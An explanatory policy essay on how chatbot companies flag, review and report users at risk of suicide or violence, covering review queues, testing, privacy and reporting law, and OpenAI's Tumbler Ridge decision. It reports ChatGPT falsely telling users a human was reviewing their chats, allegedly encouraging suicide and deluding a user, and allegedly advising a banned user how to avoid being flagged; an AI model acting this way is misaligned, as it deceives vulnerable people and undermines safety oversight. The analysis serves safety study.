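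Chatbot companies can't copy Facebook's system directly, because its strongest signals came from friends' comments, which private chats don't have. Comments such as "Tell me where you are" were typical of the most urgent cases. However, a chatbot may have months of frank messages from the person, which Facebook rarely had. The program is good evidence that a platform with a huge number of users can get flags to people and act on some of them soon enough to be useful, but much weaker evidence of how accurate such a system would be for chats.

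### Staffing and running the queue

Ranking cases by severity gets the worst ones read first, but reviewers may never reach a low-ranked case if urgent ones keep arriving. A company can prevent this by raising a case's priority as it waits. It should probably also favor users who are currently writing, since a reply or a call is most likely to reach them in time.

Reviewers' hours matter because crises often come at night. Facebook's classifier used the time and day, and Card mentions the early morning and Sundays as common times for suicidal thoughts. Rosen describes review teams that worked around the clock, though Fortune reported only that Facebook tried to have suicide specialists available at any hour.

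Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. Kirk and Alicia Shamblin (2026), whose case is one of the coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, allege in their *Amended Complaint* that his last conversation with ChatGPT lasted from about 11:35 p.m. until 4:11 a.m. A review team that worked only in the daytime would have read it after his death. If software had flagged it in the first half hour and a reviewer had read it within another hour, about three hours would have remained to find him.

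Reviewers also need to cover the languages people use. Facebook's engineers acknowledged having less training data for some languages and used multilingual classifiers to compensate. A classifier that works in 50 languages is of limited use if reviewers can read only ten of them. Machine translation can help, but it may lose the irony or slang that separates a joke from a threat.

Five minutes is also too short to read everything a heavy user has written. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers therefore need a dated list of the flagged messages, some text around each, and a summary of the rest. Facebook did something similar for its video reviewers by marking the moments that drew the most comments, reactions and reports. But if software chooses the excerpts, a reviewer may miss what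 the software missed, such as the question about the cat in the invented example. Reviewers should therefore be able to open the rest of the history when a case is unclear. To protect users' privacy, the company can require a reason for each access and keep a record of it.

Few companies could employ thousands of clinicians, and most flagged cases don't need one. Facebook used reviewers with specific training in suicide and self-harm, and one of its engineers stressed that these reviewers were not making diagnoses. OpenAI seems to reserve mental health experts for hard cases. This division of work makes sense as long as ordinary reviewers can recognize the hard cases. A company could test this by having clinicians reread a sample of the cases that reviewers dismissed.

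A well-trained reviewer still needs authority to act, or quick access to someone who has it. Otherwise the case has to wait again for a manager, and if the manager is asleep, that wait can be longer than the first. The company could let the reviewer on duty send a notice to a trusted contact, but require approval from a second person on duty before calling the police. Staff at OpenAI have reportedly lost arguments with managers over reporting violent users, so giving reviewers more authority would change some decisions as well as speed them up.

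A temporary automatic measure can reduce harm while a flagged conversation waits for review. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats that show a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way. A pause could give reviewers time to read the case. Cutting off the conversation could make things worse for someone who is suicidal, so a more cautious reply and a helpline number might be better in the meantime.

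The work can harm the reviewers. In the example above, 214 people read 103,000 severe cases a week, almost 100 a day each. Hardly anyone could do that for long without distress or numbness, and a numb reviewer may dismiss cases that need action. Limiting this reading to half of each shift would require doubling the team to about 430. Breaks, counseling and blurred images would also help. OpenAI's April outline describes how the company protects users' data from misuse by reviewers but mentions no measures to protect the reviewers.

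### False claims that a person was coming

ChatGPT has told users that a person was taking over or would review their conversation when it had no way to arrange this. The Shamblins allege that in early July 2025, three weeks before their son died, it told him that it was "letting a human take over from here". When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT allegedly answered that it could not, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became heavy. His parents say similar messages appeared five times in the minutes before his death, that only one included a crisis line number, and that nobody was notified. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to this specific allegation.

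The evidence is firmer in the case of Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness. Over about three weeks, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the world was in danger. When he realized he had been misled, he demanded that the chatbot report itself. It said it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI, and later said the chat had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

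Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full conversation. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, reports that Adler knew from his time at the company that ChatGPT had no such ability. ChatGPT's claims to the contrary were so insistent that he asked OpenAI whether this had changed, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. A spokesperson told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

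According to Futurism, ChatGPT also told Brooks that saying certain things, such as that he was in distress, would automatically raise a critical flag. Adler says the chatbot cannot start a human review or detect whether other software has flagged a conversation. An investigator therefore can't treat such statements in a transcript as evidence that the conversation was flagged or reviewed.

This also casts doubt on ChatGPT's explanation to Zane Shamblin that the message was automatic. If a separate safety system inserted it, OpenAI's software had detected the danger, and the company had written a promise it could not keep. If the language model made it up, perhaps by imitating a crisis service's chat, the software may not have detected anything. The message greeted him by name in the same casual lowercase as much of the conversation, which suggests the model wrote it. But it appeared five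 times within minutes, which looks more like a fixed response. OpenAI's logs could show whether the message came from the model or a safety system.

In either case, a false promise can be worse than none, because someone who believes that help is coming has less reason to call a friend or a crisis line. Brooks might have stopped trying to reach OpenAI himself.

He contacted the company's support staff several times, described the psychological harm he had suffered and sent excerpts. Adler found that the replies were mostly generic or beside the point, including advice about personalization settings, and that nobody passed the case to the Trust & Safety team. The classifier's accuracy didn't matter here, because the user had told a person at the company directly that he was being harmed. Such a message is usually much stronger evidence than a classifier score, so support staff need a way to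 put it near the front of the same review queue.

The false claims should be easier to prevent than most chatbot errors. If a company has no way to hand a conversation to a person, any chatbot message saying that this has happened is false, and the wording is distinctive enough for a simple classifier to catch. A company that can hand conversations over can let the chatbot announce a review only after the review system confirms that it has opened a case.

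### Testing the whole path

The most direct way for a company to check whether flags reach a person is to plant test cases, which are fictional conversations on accounts that look ordinary to reviewers. Even thorough testing of the classifier doesn't show this. Clinicians can write the scripts and vary the language, time of day and severity. Some cases should be harmless but look alarming, such as a novelist's draft, so that reviewers can't pass by escalating everything. The company records when each case reaches each step and stops it before anyone contacts the police or a relative.

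If all 60 planted cases reach a reviewer, the company can be about 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of similar cases would too. Sixty extra cases would add very little to a queue of 100,000.

For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), outside testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents. The parents received no alerts about these subjects. Chakarian (2026) covered the results for the Los Angeles Times in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

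The sample is small, but it is enough to rule out a reliable alert system. If each account was an independent test, an alert rate much above 20 percent would make 13 attempts without an alert unlikely. The results don't show why no alert was sent. The software may not have flagged the chats, or the flags may have waited too long in a queue. Reviewers may also have read the chats and decided against an alert, since OpenAI says it notifies parents only in rare cases of possible acute distress. The accounts were also new, so a system that depends on a user's history had little data to use.

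The company's own records can provide other measures. Each can look good for the wrong reason.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags reviewed | Flags that a person read, divided by all flags | Raising the threshold improves it even if nobody reads more |
| Share of reviews acted on | Reviews that led to action, divided by all reviews | A low share may mean poor flags or reviewers who dismiss too much |
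| Time from flag to decision | The median, and the time within which 95 percent of cases are decided | Cases that nobody opens have no decision time and may drop out |

The slowest cases matter more than the average. A team could decide half its cases within ten minutes and still leave one in 20 until the next day. The company can include unopened cases in the figures by counting how long each has waited so far.

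Some failures will become visible only after someone dies. When a company learns of a death from a family, the police or a lawsuit, it can check the account's records to see how the software scored the conversations, which ones it flagged and whether anyone read the flagged ones. Reviewers who know about the death will tend to find the warning signs obvious. To correct for this, the company can mix the user's conversation with similar ones from users who survived, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes which they would have escalated.

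Such reviews cover only the deaths that someone connects to the chatbot, and many families would never look at the chat history. Alicia Shamblin says she looked at her son's ChatGPT history because his roommate suggested it, and that she had to reset his password to get in.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. Constantin describes its subject as violence prevention, so it may not cover self-harm. Company figures also have a predictable bias because, as Adler warned in a post quoted by Santa Clara University, AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. An independent auditor with access to the logs could run the planted tests and find the step where each failed case stopped, which the Youth AI Safety Institute could not do from outside.

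## What privacy law permits and what reporting law requires

In an emergency, privacy law rarely forbids a reviewer from telling someone that a user is in danger. Privacy laws in the United States, the European Union and Canada all have exceptions for danger to life, so a company that stays silent in such a case is usually following its own policy.

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told Canadian ministers that under its revised protocol it would refer the shooter's account to the police (Bruno, 2026, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*). The US emergency exception had not changed since OpenAI banned the account. Companies under the same exception have also chosen different rules. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compared the public documents of six US chatbot companies. Only OpenAI's documents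 limited police referrals to cases of danger to others. The other five companies' documents do not rule out sending the police a conversation about self-harm.

### The emergency exceptions

| Law | Kind of danger | Whom the company may tell | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act, section 2702(b)(8) | "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" | A government body | Does not cover relatives or friends |
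| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Articles 6 and 9 | A threat to the "vital interests of the data subject or of another natural person" | Anyone, if telling them is necessary | For health data, the user must be "physically or legally incapable of giving consent" |
| Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, section 7(3)(e) | "an emergency that threatens the life, health or security of an individual" | A person who needs the information because of the emergency | The company must inform the user in writing without delay |

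The US Stored Communications Act dates from 1986 and was written for email and similar services. It generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of users' communications, but it makes an exception for emergencies involving danger of death or serious physical injury to "any person". Under the text published by FindLaw, the provider must believe "in good faith" that the emergency requires disclosure without delay. An honest belief is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong. "Any person" includes the user, so the Act did not prevent OpenAI from calling the police about suicidal users in 2025. OpenAI chose not to call them in order to protect those users' privacy.

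Under the exception, a company could send a conversation to the police but not to the user's family. It might not be able to give the family even a summary, because US law treats information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message as part of its contents. Consent is a separate exception, and a user who names a trusted contact has presumably given it.

Disclosing chats to foreign police is also harder, because the Act's definition of a governmental entity covers only federal, state and local bodies in the United States. To send a chat to the Canadian police, a US company would need another legal ground, such as consent through its terms of use, or would have to go through an American agency. An agency can relay such information. In a Florida case that TechSpot describes, OpenAI told the FBI about a user's plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and the FBI passed the information to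 local police.

EU data protection law is stricter about flagging suicide risk than about flagging threats of violence. A note that someone is suicidal is probably health data, which needs stronger protection. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) concludes that explicit consent is often the only reliable legal basis for a commercial health chatbot. The vital-interests ground is hard to use instead, because a suicidal adult who is typing may well be capable of consenting. A threat against somebody else often contains no health data, so the broader test in Article 6 of the GDPR may be enough. The GDPR also applies to the scan itself, which takes place before anyone knows whether there is an emergency. This may be one reason Facebook left the European Union out of its suicide-prevention program.

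Canada's exception is the most flexible about whom a company can tell, but it requires the company to inform the user afterward. None of the six companies Cheon and colleagues studied says it notifies users after a referral. A second Canadian exception lets a company tell a government institution about a crime that is about to happen, without the same duty to inform the user. A company could use it for planned violence but not for suicide, which is not a crime.

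Suppose the woman in the invented example had not named her sister as a trusted contact. In the United States, the company could tell the police about her messages but probably not her sister. In Canada, it could tell the sister, but would then have to inform the woman in writing that it had done so. In the European Union, it would first have to determine whether the woman was still able to consent.

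### Whether the US law covers chatbots

The Stored Communications Act regulates services that let people send and receive electronic communications and services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot doesn't fit either category perfectly, because the user is writing to the company's own software rather than to another person.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act does apply. She writes that courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication for more than 20 years, and that they have counted search queries as contents. She has weaker evidence that the US government agrees. A federal agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, but she concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. Lawyers on a panel reported by the law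 firm Perkins Coie also thought the Act probably covers many chatbots.

It is unclear whether the Act bars chatbot companies from disclosing conversations. Its ban on disclosure by storage and processing services covers only data that they hold "solely" to provide those services and may not access to provide others. Many chatbot companies reserve the right to use conversations for training or safety, so the ban may not apply to them. The Act also lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure. If the recipient is the chatbot company, it could perhaps consent itself.

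Whether the Act covers chatbots hardly matters for an emergency call to the police, because its exception would allow the call anyway. The uncertainty matters more for contact with relatives, and for users who seem dangerous but not imminently so. A company that thinks the Act applies has a legal reason not to disclose those conversations.

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, objects that a legal framework for email and messaging now governs chatbot conversations, which are unusually intimate and hard to interpret. The Act requires the US attorney general to report yearly to Congress on the number of accounts from which the Department of Justice received these voluntary emergency disclosures, but the count excludes disclosures made directly to local police.

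### Child abuse material

US law permits emergency disclosures but does not require them. It does require a provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. The company made about two referrals a day to law enforcement in the third quarter.

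The legal duty only partly explains this gap. Abuse images are illegal in themselves and easier to judge than messages, and software can recognize copies of known images. Mandatory reporting of threats would require much more judgment, and the clearinghouse would receive far more mistaken reports.

Even the simpler system has trouble with volume. Cheon and colleagues cite research that found poor-quality reports and overloaded police.

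The law requires providers to report abuse material but not to search for it. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that this distinction has helped the law survive constitutional challenges. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. If the government ordered a company to search, a court might treat the company as a government agent. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court upheld the reporting rule because providers remain free not to search.

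### The therapist's duty to protect

People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told his clinicians that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who released him after he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. He later killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person.

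The clinicians in *Tarasoff* had told the police, but that wasn't enough to meet their duty. Under California's current statute, therapists can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the police and the intended victim. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that allow a warning without requiring one, and four that have neither rule.

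Lior favors a narrow duty to warn for chatbot companies. She argues that they, like therapists, may have special knowledge of a danger, and that a warning from them would break a weaker promise of confidentiality than a therapist's. A negligence claim based on this duty would also avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. She considers Tumbler Ridge a relatively straightforward case because software had flagged the account and people had reviewed it.

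Her point about confidentiality is less persuasive than her point about knowledge. Legal protection for chats may be weak, but many users write as if they were confiding in a doctor. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that people would hold back from seeking help if chats had no privacy protection. A user who expects to be reported may stop writing about violence, and the company would lose that warning.

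Lior also raises serious objections. Trained therapists find violence hard to predict, and a content reviewer knows much less about the person. A chatbot company may have hundreds of millions of users, compared with a therapist's dozens of patients, so even a low error rate would produce many false reports. Often there is also no identifiable victim. Someone planning to attack a crowd may name nobody, which makes it unclear whom the company would have to protect.

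In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Canadian law professor Robert Diab argues that the police and mental-health professionals already knew a good deal about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's history, including concerns about firearms, while OpenAI had only her chats. This makes it less certain that a report from OpenAI would have prevented the attack. But a report might still have helped, because new evidence can change how the police see an old case.

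A duty modeled on *Tarasoff* would fit the suicide cases less well. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend the duty to warning the parents of a suicidal patient, though it recognized that a psychiatrist could be negligent in failing to prevent a suicide. Lior suggests that a duty for chatbot companies could include self-harm and that even adult users might have to name an emergency contact. Companies would then know whom to tell, but people would have to name someone before they could use the product.

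### Article 18 in the European Union

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act contains a broader reporting duty. A hosting service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned when it becomes aware of information that suggests "a criminal offence involving a threat to the life or safety of a person". The duty covers offenses that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen.

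Article 18 applies to chatbots only if they provide "hosting", which means storing information that users provide, at their request. ChatGPT keeps a history that users can return to, which looks like hosting. Storage can count even if nobody else sees the chats. But the main service is generating answers, and a court could regard the storage as incidental. OpenAI publishes yearly transparency reports under the Act, which suggests that it accepts some obligations but doesn't settle whether Article 18 covers ordinary chats.

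If the article applies, a company would have to report a credible murder plan that its staff had reviewed. It is unclear whether a company "becomes aware" of a plan that its software has flagged but no person has read. Suicide is not a crime, so the article would not require a report about a user who threatens only themselves.

### California and New York

Two US states have laws that deal directly with suicide risk in companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service.

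Both laws define the chatbots they cover by how the software can behave. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* notes that California's definition covers adaptive, human-like systems that can sustain a relationship over many interactions. A general-purpose chatbot with memory may therefore qualify even if its maker never calls it a companion. New York's definition also refers to remembering earlier interactions and asking unprompted questions about emotions.

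From July 2027, California operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous year and describe their protocols, without identifying users. The number will be hard to interpret because a company with a poor classifier could report few referrals and appear to have few users in crisis, while another could raise its total by showing the hotline after every mention of death.

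Neither California's law nor New York's requires an employee to read a flagged conversation or contact anyone. Both require the kind of hotline referrals that OpenAI and Google describe in the Raine and Gavalas cases. But the families also allege that the chatbots encouraged suicide, which California's protocol is supposed to prevent. People injured by a violation of the California law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law.

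### Bills since Tumbler Ridge

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. By December 5 the minister responsible had appeared before the House of Commons committee studying it, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). To become law, the bill must still pass the remaining stages in the House and the Senate, as CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) explains.

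Section 51 of the bill, in the version published by the Parliament of Canada, covers users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone else. The chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets them interact with a human being. This is stricter than showing the number of a hotline that might be closed. But the human being would be at the crisis service, the user would still have to make contact, and nobody at the company would need to see the chat.

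The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group, objects that section 51 would refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the police. That seems to misread the section, which requires the chatbot to direct the user to help and does not mention sending the conversation anywhere. Section 52 would let the government add measures by regulation, so a later rule might require conversations to be sent.

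Under section 58, companies would have to give a new regulator a safety plan describing the criteria and processes, "if any", that they use to decide whether to notify the police of a threat to others. They would also have to report how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The plan must also cover staffing, which could reveal how many reviewers a company has. However, the public version may omit confidential commercial information and must omit the circumstances of each notification.

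The bill would thus make referral policies more visible without requiring referrals. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked for changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. According to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), the federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to them. Diab told the news agency behind that report that current offenses and Bill C-34 would be adequate. He opposes mandatory reporting because it could lead companies to report too much, overwhelm the police and damage users' trust.

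US proposals concentrate on children and on the chatbot's own conduct. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced before the shooting, would require age checks and ban minors from companion chatbots. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, sending it to the full Senate. The CHATBOT Act, from the same month, would introduce parental controls and consent rules. A company could comply with age checks and parental controls without reporting an adult's threat to anyone. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) describes two further bills that would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines and payments to victims when chatbots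 take part in crimes.

### How a duty can reward looking less

A duty that depends on knowledge may discourage a company from finding out. Lior and de Mello Barreto both raise this problem, which has five steps:

1. A company has to act only if it knows of a danger.
2. A flag is evidence that it knew, especially if an employee read the conversation.
3. Acting is expensive, and failing to act after a flag can lead to a lawsuit.
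4. A company that looks less has fewer flags, and so less evidence of knowledge.
5. The company therefore saves money by looking less.

A company may not need actual knowledge of a danger to be liable. The *Tarasoff* duty also covers a therapist who should have recognized the danger, and Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense now that the risks are well known. The Raines' design-defect claim doesn't depend on knowledge either. But a rule about what a company should have known requires a standard for how carefully it should look, and courts have not yet set one for chatbots.

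The fourth premise is weaker for software than for people. New York requires efforts to detect suicidal users, and California requires crisis referrals, which are impossible without detection. A company covered by these laws can't switch off its classifier, but it can decide not to employ reviewers and then argue that no person knew what the flags meant. OpenAI is in a weaker position over Tumbler Ridge partly because its staff did read the conversations. A company that had banned the account automatically might have been easier to defend, though it would have done no more to help the victims.

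A duty to report child abuse material does not always stop companies from looking for it. OpenAI makes hundreds of reports a day, although US law doesn't require it to search. But as de Mello Barreto points out, Meta encrypts WhatsApp messages by default and therefore can't detect abuse material in them. This shows that a company can lawfully make itself unable to read its users' conversations, but not that Meta wanted to avoid reports, as there are good privacy reasons to encrypt messages.

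Under a duty to monitor, companies would no longer benefit from monitoring less, because failing to monitor would break the law. In the United States, such a duty would raise the Fourth Amendment problem that the child abuse law avoids. In the European Union, Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor on the services it covers. Lawmakers could instead require human review of the most serious conversations that companies' software already flags. This would affect far fewer users, though a US court might still ask whether the government had ordered a search.

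Legal protection for good-faith reports would address the cost of acting. Its design matters, as the earlier threshold formula, *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), shows when we count only what a false alarm (*F*) and a miss (*M*) cost the company:

| Legal rule | Cost of a wrong report | Cost of a missed case | Probability above which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for wrong reports | 1 | 0 | 100% |
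| Equal liability for both | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Liability only for missed cases | 0 | 1 | 0% |

If the law protected every report but punished every missed case, a company would do best to report everyone who showed any sign of danger, and users and the police would bear the consequences of the mistakes. The law should therefore also protect a company whose trained reviewer read the case promptly, reasonably decided not to report it and recorded the reasons. This would make reviewing a case legally safer than leaving it unread, and the company would be judged on how it made the decision rather than on whether its prediction was correct.

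Another possibility is to require record-keeping, which De Mello Barreto compares to US banking law. Banks must keep certain records that the government can obtain only through legal process. Records of flags and reviewers' decisions would help a court establish which step failed, but they would not help a user in time unless somebody read them.

Bill C-34's disclosure rule has a small version of the incentive problem. A company with no criteria for notifying the police has none to publish, so its safety plan could be shorter than a more careful competitor's. The regulator would have to treat the missing criteria as a warning sign.

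### Conversations that nobody can review

Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the AI provider keeps no copy of their messages after answering them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advertises a conference session that advises companies to ask providers for such options. The provider can still run a classifier while it processes a message and can block the reply. But unless it makes an exception for flagged messages, a reviewer who opens the case later cannot read them. The provider could keep a count of flags, which would indicate a problem but not its nature.

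Meta has gone further with a product for ordinary users. Christakis writes that in May 2026 the company launched a WhatsApp mode in which it can't read users' conversations with its chatbot, because they are processed in hardware sealed off from Meta. The police can't get these chats from Meta and hackers would find them hard to steal, but Meta can't review them for signs of danger either. If the safety software ran inside the sealed hardware, it might still be able to show an automatic crisis message.

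Responsibility is also unclear when one company builds an app on another's model. The model provider may receive the messages but often knows only which business sent them, not the user's name or address, so it could not send help even if a reviewer saw the danger. The app company has the account details but may have no classifier or reviewers. If it runs a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers, the model's maker receives none of the messages.

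State laws such as SB 243 place their duties on the operator that offers the chatbot to the public, which is usually the app company. When a separate model provider produces the flags, a contract could require it to send them to the app company with an anonymous user number, which the app company could match to an account. The app company would then need a reviewer on duty to receive them.

Osler considers Bill C-34 unlikely to cover tools that employers provide only to their own staff, because the public cannot use them. An employee who writes about suicide to a workplace chatbot could then have less protection than if they used a public chatbot at home. The employee might not want a human reviewer at work either, since they could reasonably fear that their employer would read the conversation.

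## Deciding whether to tell the police about a threat of violence

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's software flagged the user's ChatGPT account in June 2025, employees read what she had written about violence, and the company banned her without telling the police. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

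### Three accounts of one decision

OpenAI, reporters and the people suing the company agree on these events but differ on how the company decided not to call the police.

OpenAI has said the case did not meet its standard for referral to the police. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. In apologizing, he did not concede that anyone had broken the company's rules.

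The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account. According to Mint's summary of the newspaper's later reporting, the user had described gun violence over several days. Some employees saw this as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police, but company leaders decided against it. Mother Jones, as quoted by Global News, reported that the ban followed a discussion of an attack on a famous shopping mall.

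Plaintiffs in 30 lawsuits filed on September 2, 2026, allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, Canada's federal police. They allege that the company's global affairs team overruled the investigators (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Chris Lehane leads that team, which handles public relations and policy.

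| Question | OpenAI | Press reports | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the account stand out? | Violent content that broke its rules | Several days of gun violence, and a mall as a target | "Gun violence activity and planning" |
| What did reviewers conclude? | No credible and imminent planning | Some wanted to call the police | Investigators recommended calling the police |
| Who decided? | Lehane had no part in it | Company leaders | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
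| What about the second account? | The company learned of it after the attack | ChatGPT advised her on avoiding another flag | OpenAI tells banned users how to return |

The claim about Lehane is the weakest part of the plaintiffs' account, and they make it only "on information and belief". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that politics or public relations played any role. But in the statement Bond quotes, he did not deny that investigators had recommended a report. The claim that they had is better supported, because the Wall Street Journal's sources also describe employees who wanted to call the police.

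The remedy depends on who made the decision. If lawyers applied a written standard and found that the case didn't meet it, the company needs a better standard. If an executive outside the review overruled trained investigators, the company needs to change who makes the final decision, or at least require anyone who overrules the investigators to record a reason. Notes and emails from June 2025 could show which happened.

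OpenAI may have been right that no attack was imminent, since the shooting came eight months later. An imminence test suits a dispatcher deciding whether to send a police car tonight, but it works less well for a mass shooting, which someone may think about for months. A reviewer who applies the test faithfully can dismiss a person who is slowly becoming more dangerous.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, and a police report would not have depended on OpenAI recognizing her when she came back. If the Mother Jones report is right, the chatbot told her, on the second account, how to disguise her messages to avoid being flagged again. She also knew by then that the company was watching for such content. Gulf News reports that the plaintiffs also allege OpenAI gives banned users tips on getting around a 30-day suspension.

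### Ten test cases in the summer of 2025

That same summer, OpenAI employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to decide which cases should go to the police. They worked through about ten examples, according to Mint. The investigators wanted far more than the 15 to 30 referrals a year OpenAI was then making. The lawyers, reportedly echoing Altman's views, argued for more privacy. The company also cited the distress that an unannounced police visit may cause a young person and their family.

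Two of the cases involved high-school students. OpenAI had told the police about a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. Employees also debated reporting a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT. He had uploaded a map of the school and photographs of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him.

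The main difference seems to be that the Texas student presented his scenario as a fantasy. That is reasonable to consider, since many people write violent fiction and very few of them hurt anyone. But a story did not need the photograph of him holding a gun or the map of his school. Those details connected the fantasy to his own life, and a reviewer could have given them more weight than the word "fantasize".

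Employees know of no violence by the Texas student since then. This is only weak evidence that the decision was right, because most people who alarm a reviewer will never attack anyone, whether or not the police hear about them. Likewise, if the Tennessee student never attacks anyone, that will not prove the referral prevented a shooting.

The investigators and the lawyers could have agreed on every fact and still reached different conclusions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 users a year write something about as alarming as these cases, that ten of them go on to attack people, and that a police report would stop half of those attacks. Reporting everyone would prevent five attacks and send the police after 9,990 people who were never going to attack, or about 2,000 for each attack prevented. People may disagree about whether that is acceptable, depending on whether they think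 more about the victims or about the families with police at the door.

A company willing to accept at most 99 mistaken reports for each attack prevented would have to find a smaller group of users about 20 times as dangerous as the 10,000. Photographs with weapons, maps and repeated returns to the same target might help reviewers identify that group. The police could narrow it further with information a chatbot company lacks, such as firearms records and earlier complaints.

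This last possibility weakens the lawyers' argument somewhat, because a report does not have to end in a raid. An officer can check the records first and find nothing that justifies a visit. The user still loses some privacy, but much less than in an armed search. But OpenAI can't control what the police do with a report, so it has to consider the worse outcomes too.

### The April 2026 criteria

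OpenAI published its current standard on April 28, 2026, two and a half months after the attack. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI says the criteria are flexible because a user may pose a real risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack.

The standard still requires the danger to be both imminent and credible. The change is in how much the user has to say before a reviewer can conclude that it is.

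It is uncertain whether what is publicly known about June 2025 would meet the criteria. The user had reportedly named a target, the mall. The plaintiffs' description of the flag suggests that she had also discussed guns. No public account mentions a date. The missing date would have ruled out a referral under a rule that required all three, but it no longer does so by itself under the April criteria. A strict reviewer could still decide that an attack with no date was not imminent.

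OpenAI says it would refer the account to the police today. Either its reviewers now read "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests, or the company is judging the case with knowledge of how it ended. The usual way to check for hindsight bias is to show the file, without the outcome, to reviewers who don't know the case, but almost all of OpenAI's reviewers would recognize this one.

The Texas student's case would be a better test of the new criteria. His chats included a target and apparent access to a gun, but no reported date, and no attack has followed that could bias the judgment. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it would report him now. If it would not, the criteria may have changed less than the company's statement about Tumbler Ridge suggests.

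A report in June 2025 might also have pointed the police to the wrong place, because it would have mentioned a mall and the attack took place in a school. The most useful information in it would have been her name, which the police already knew.

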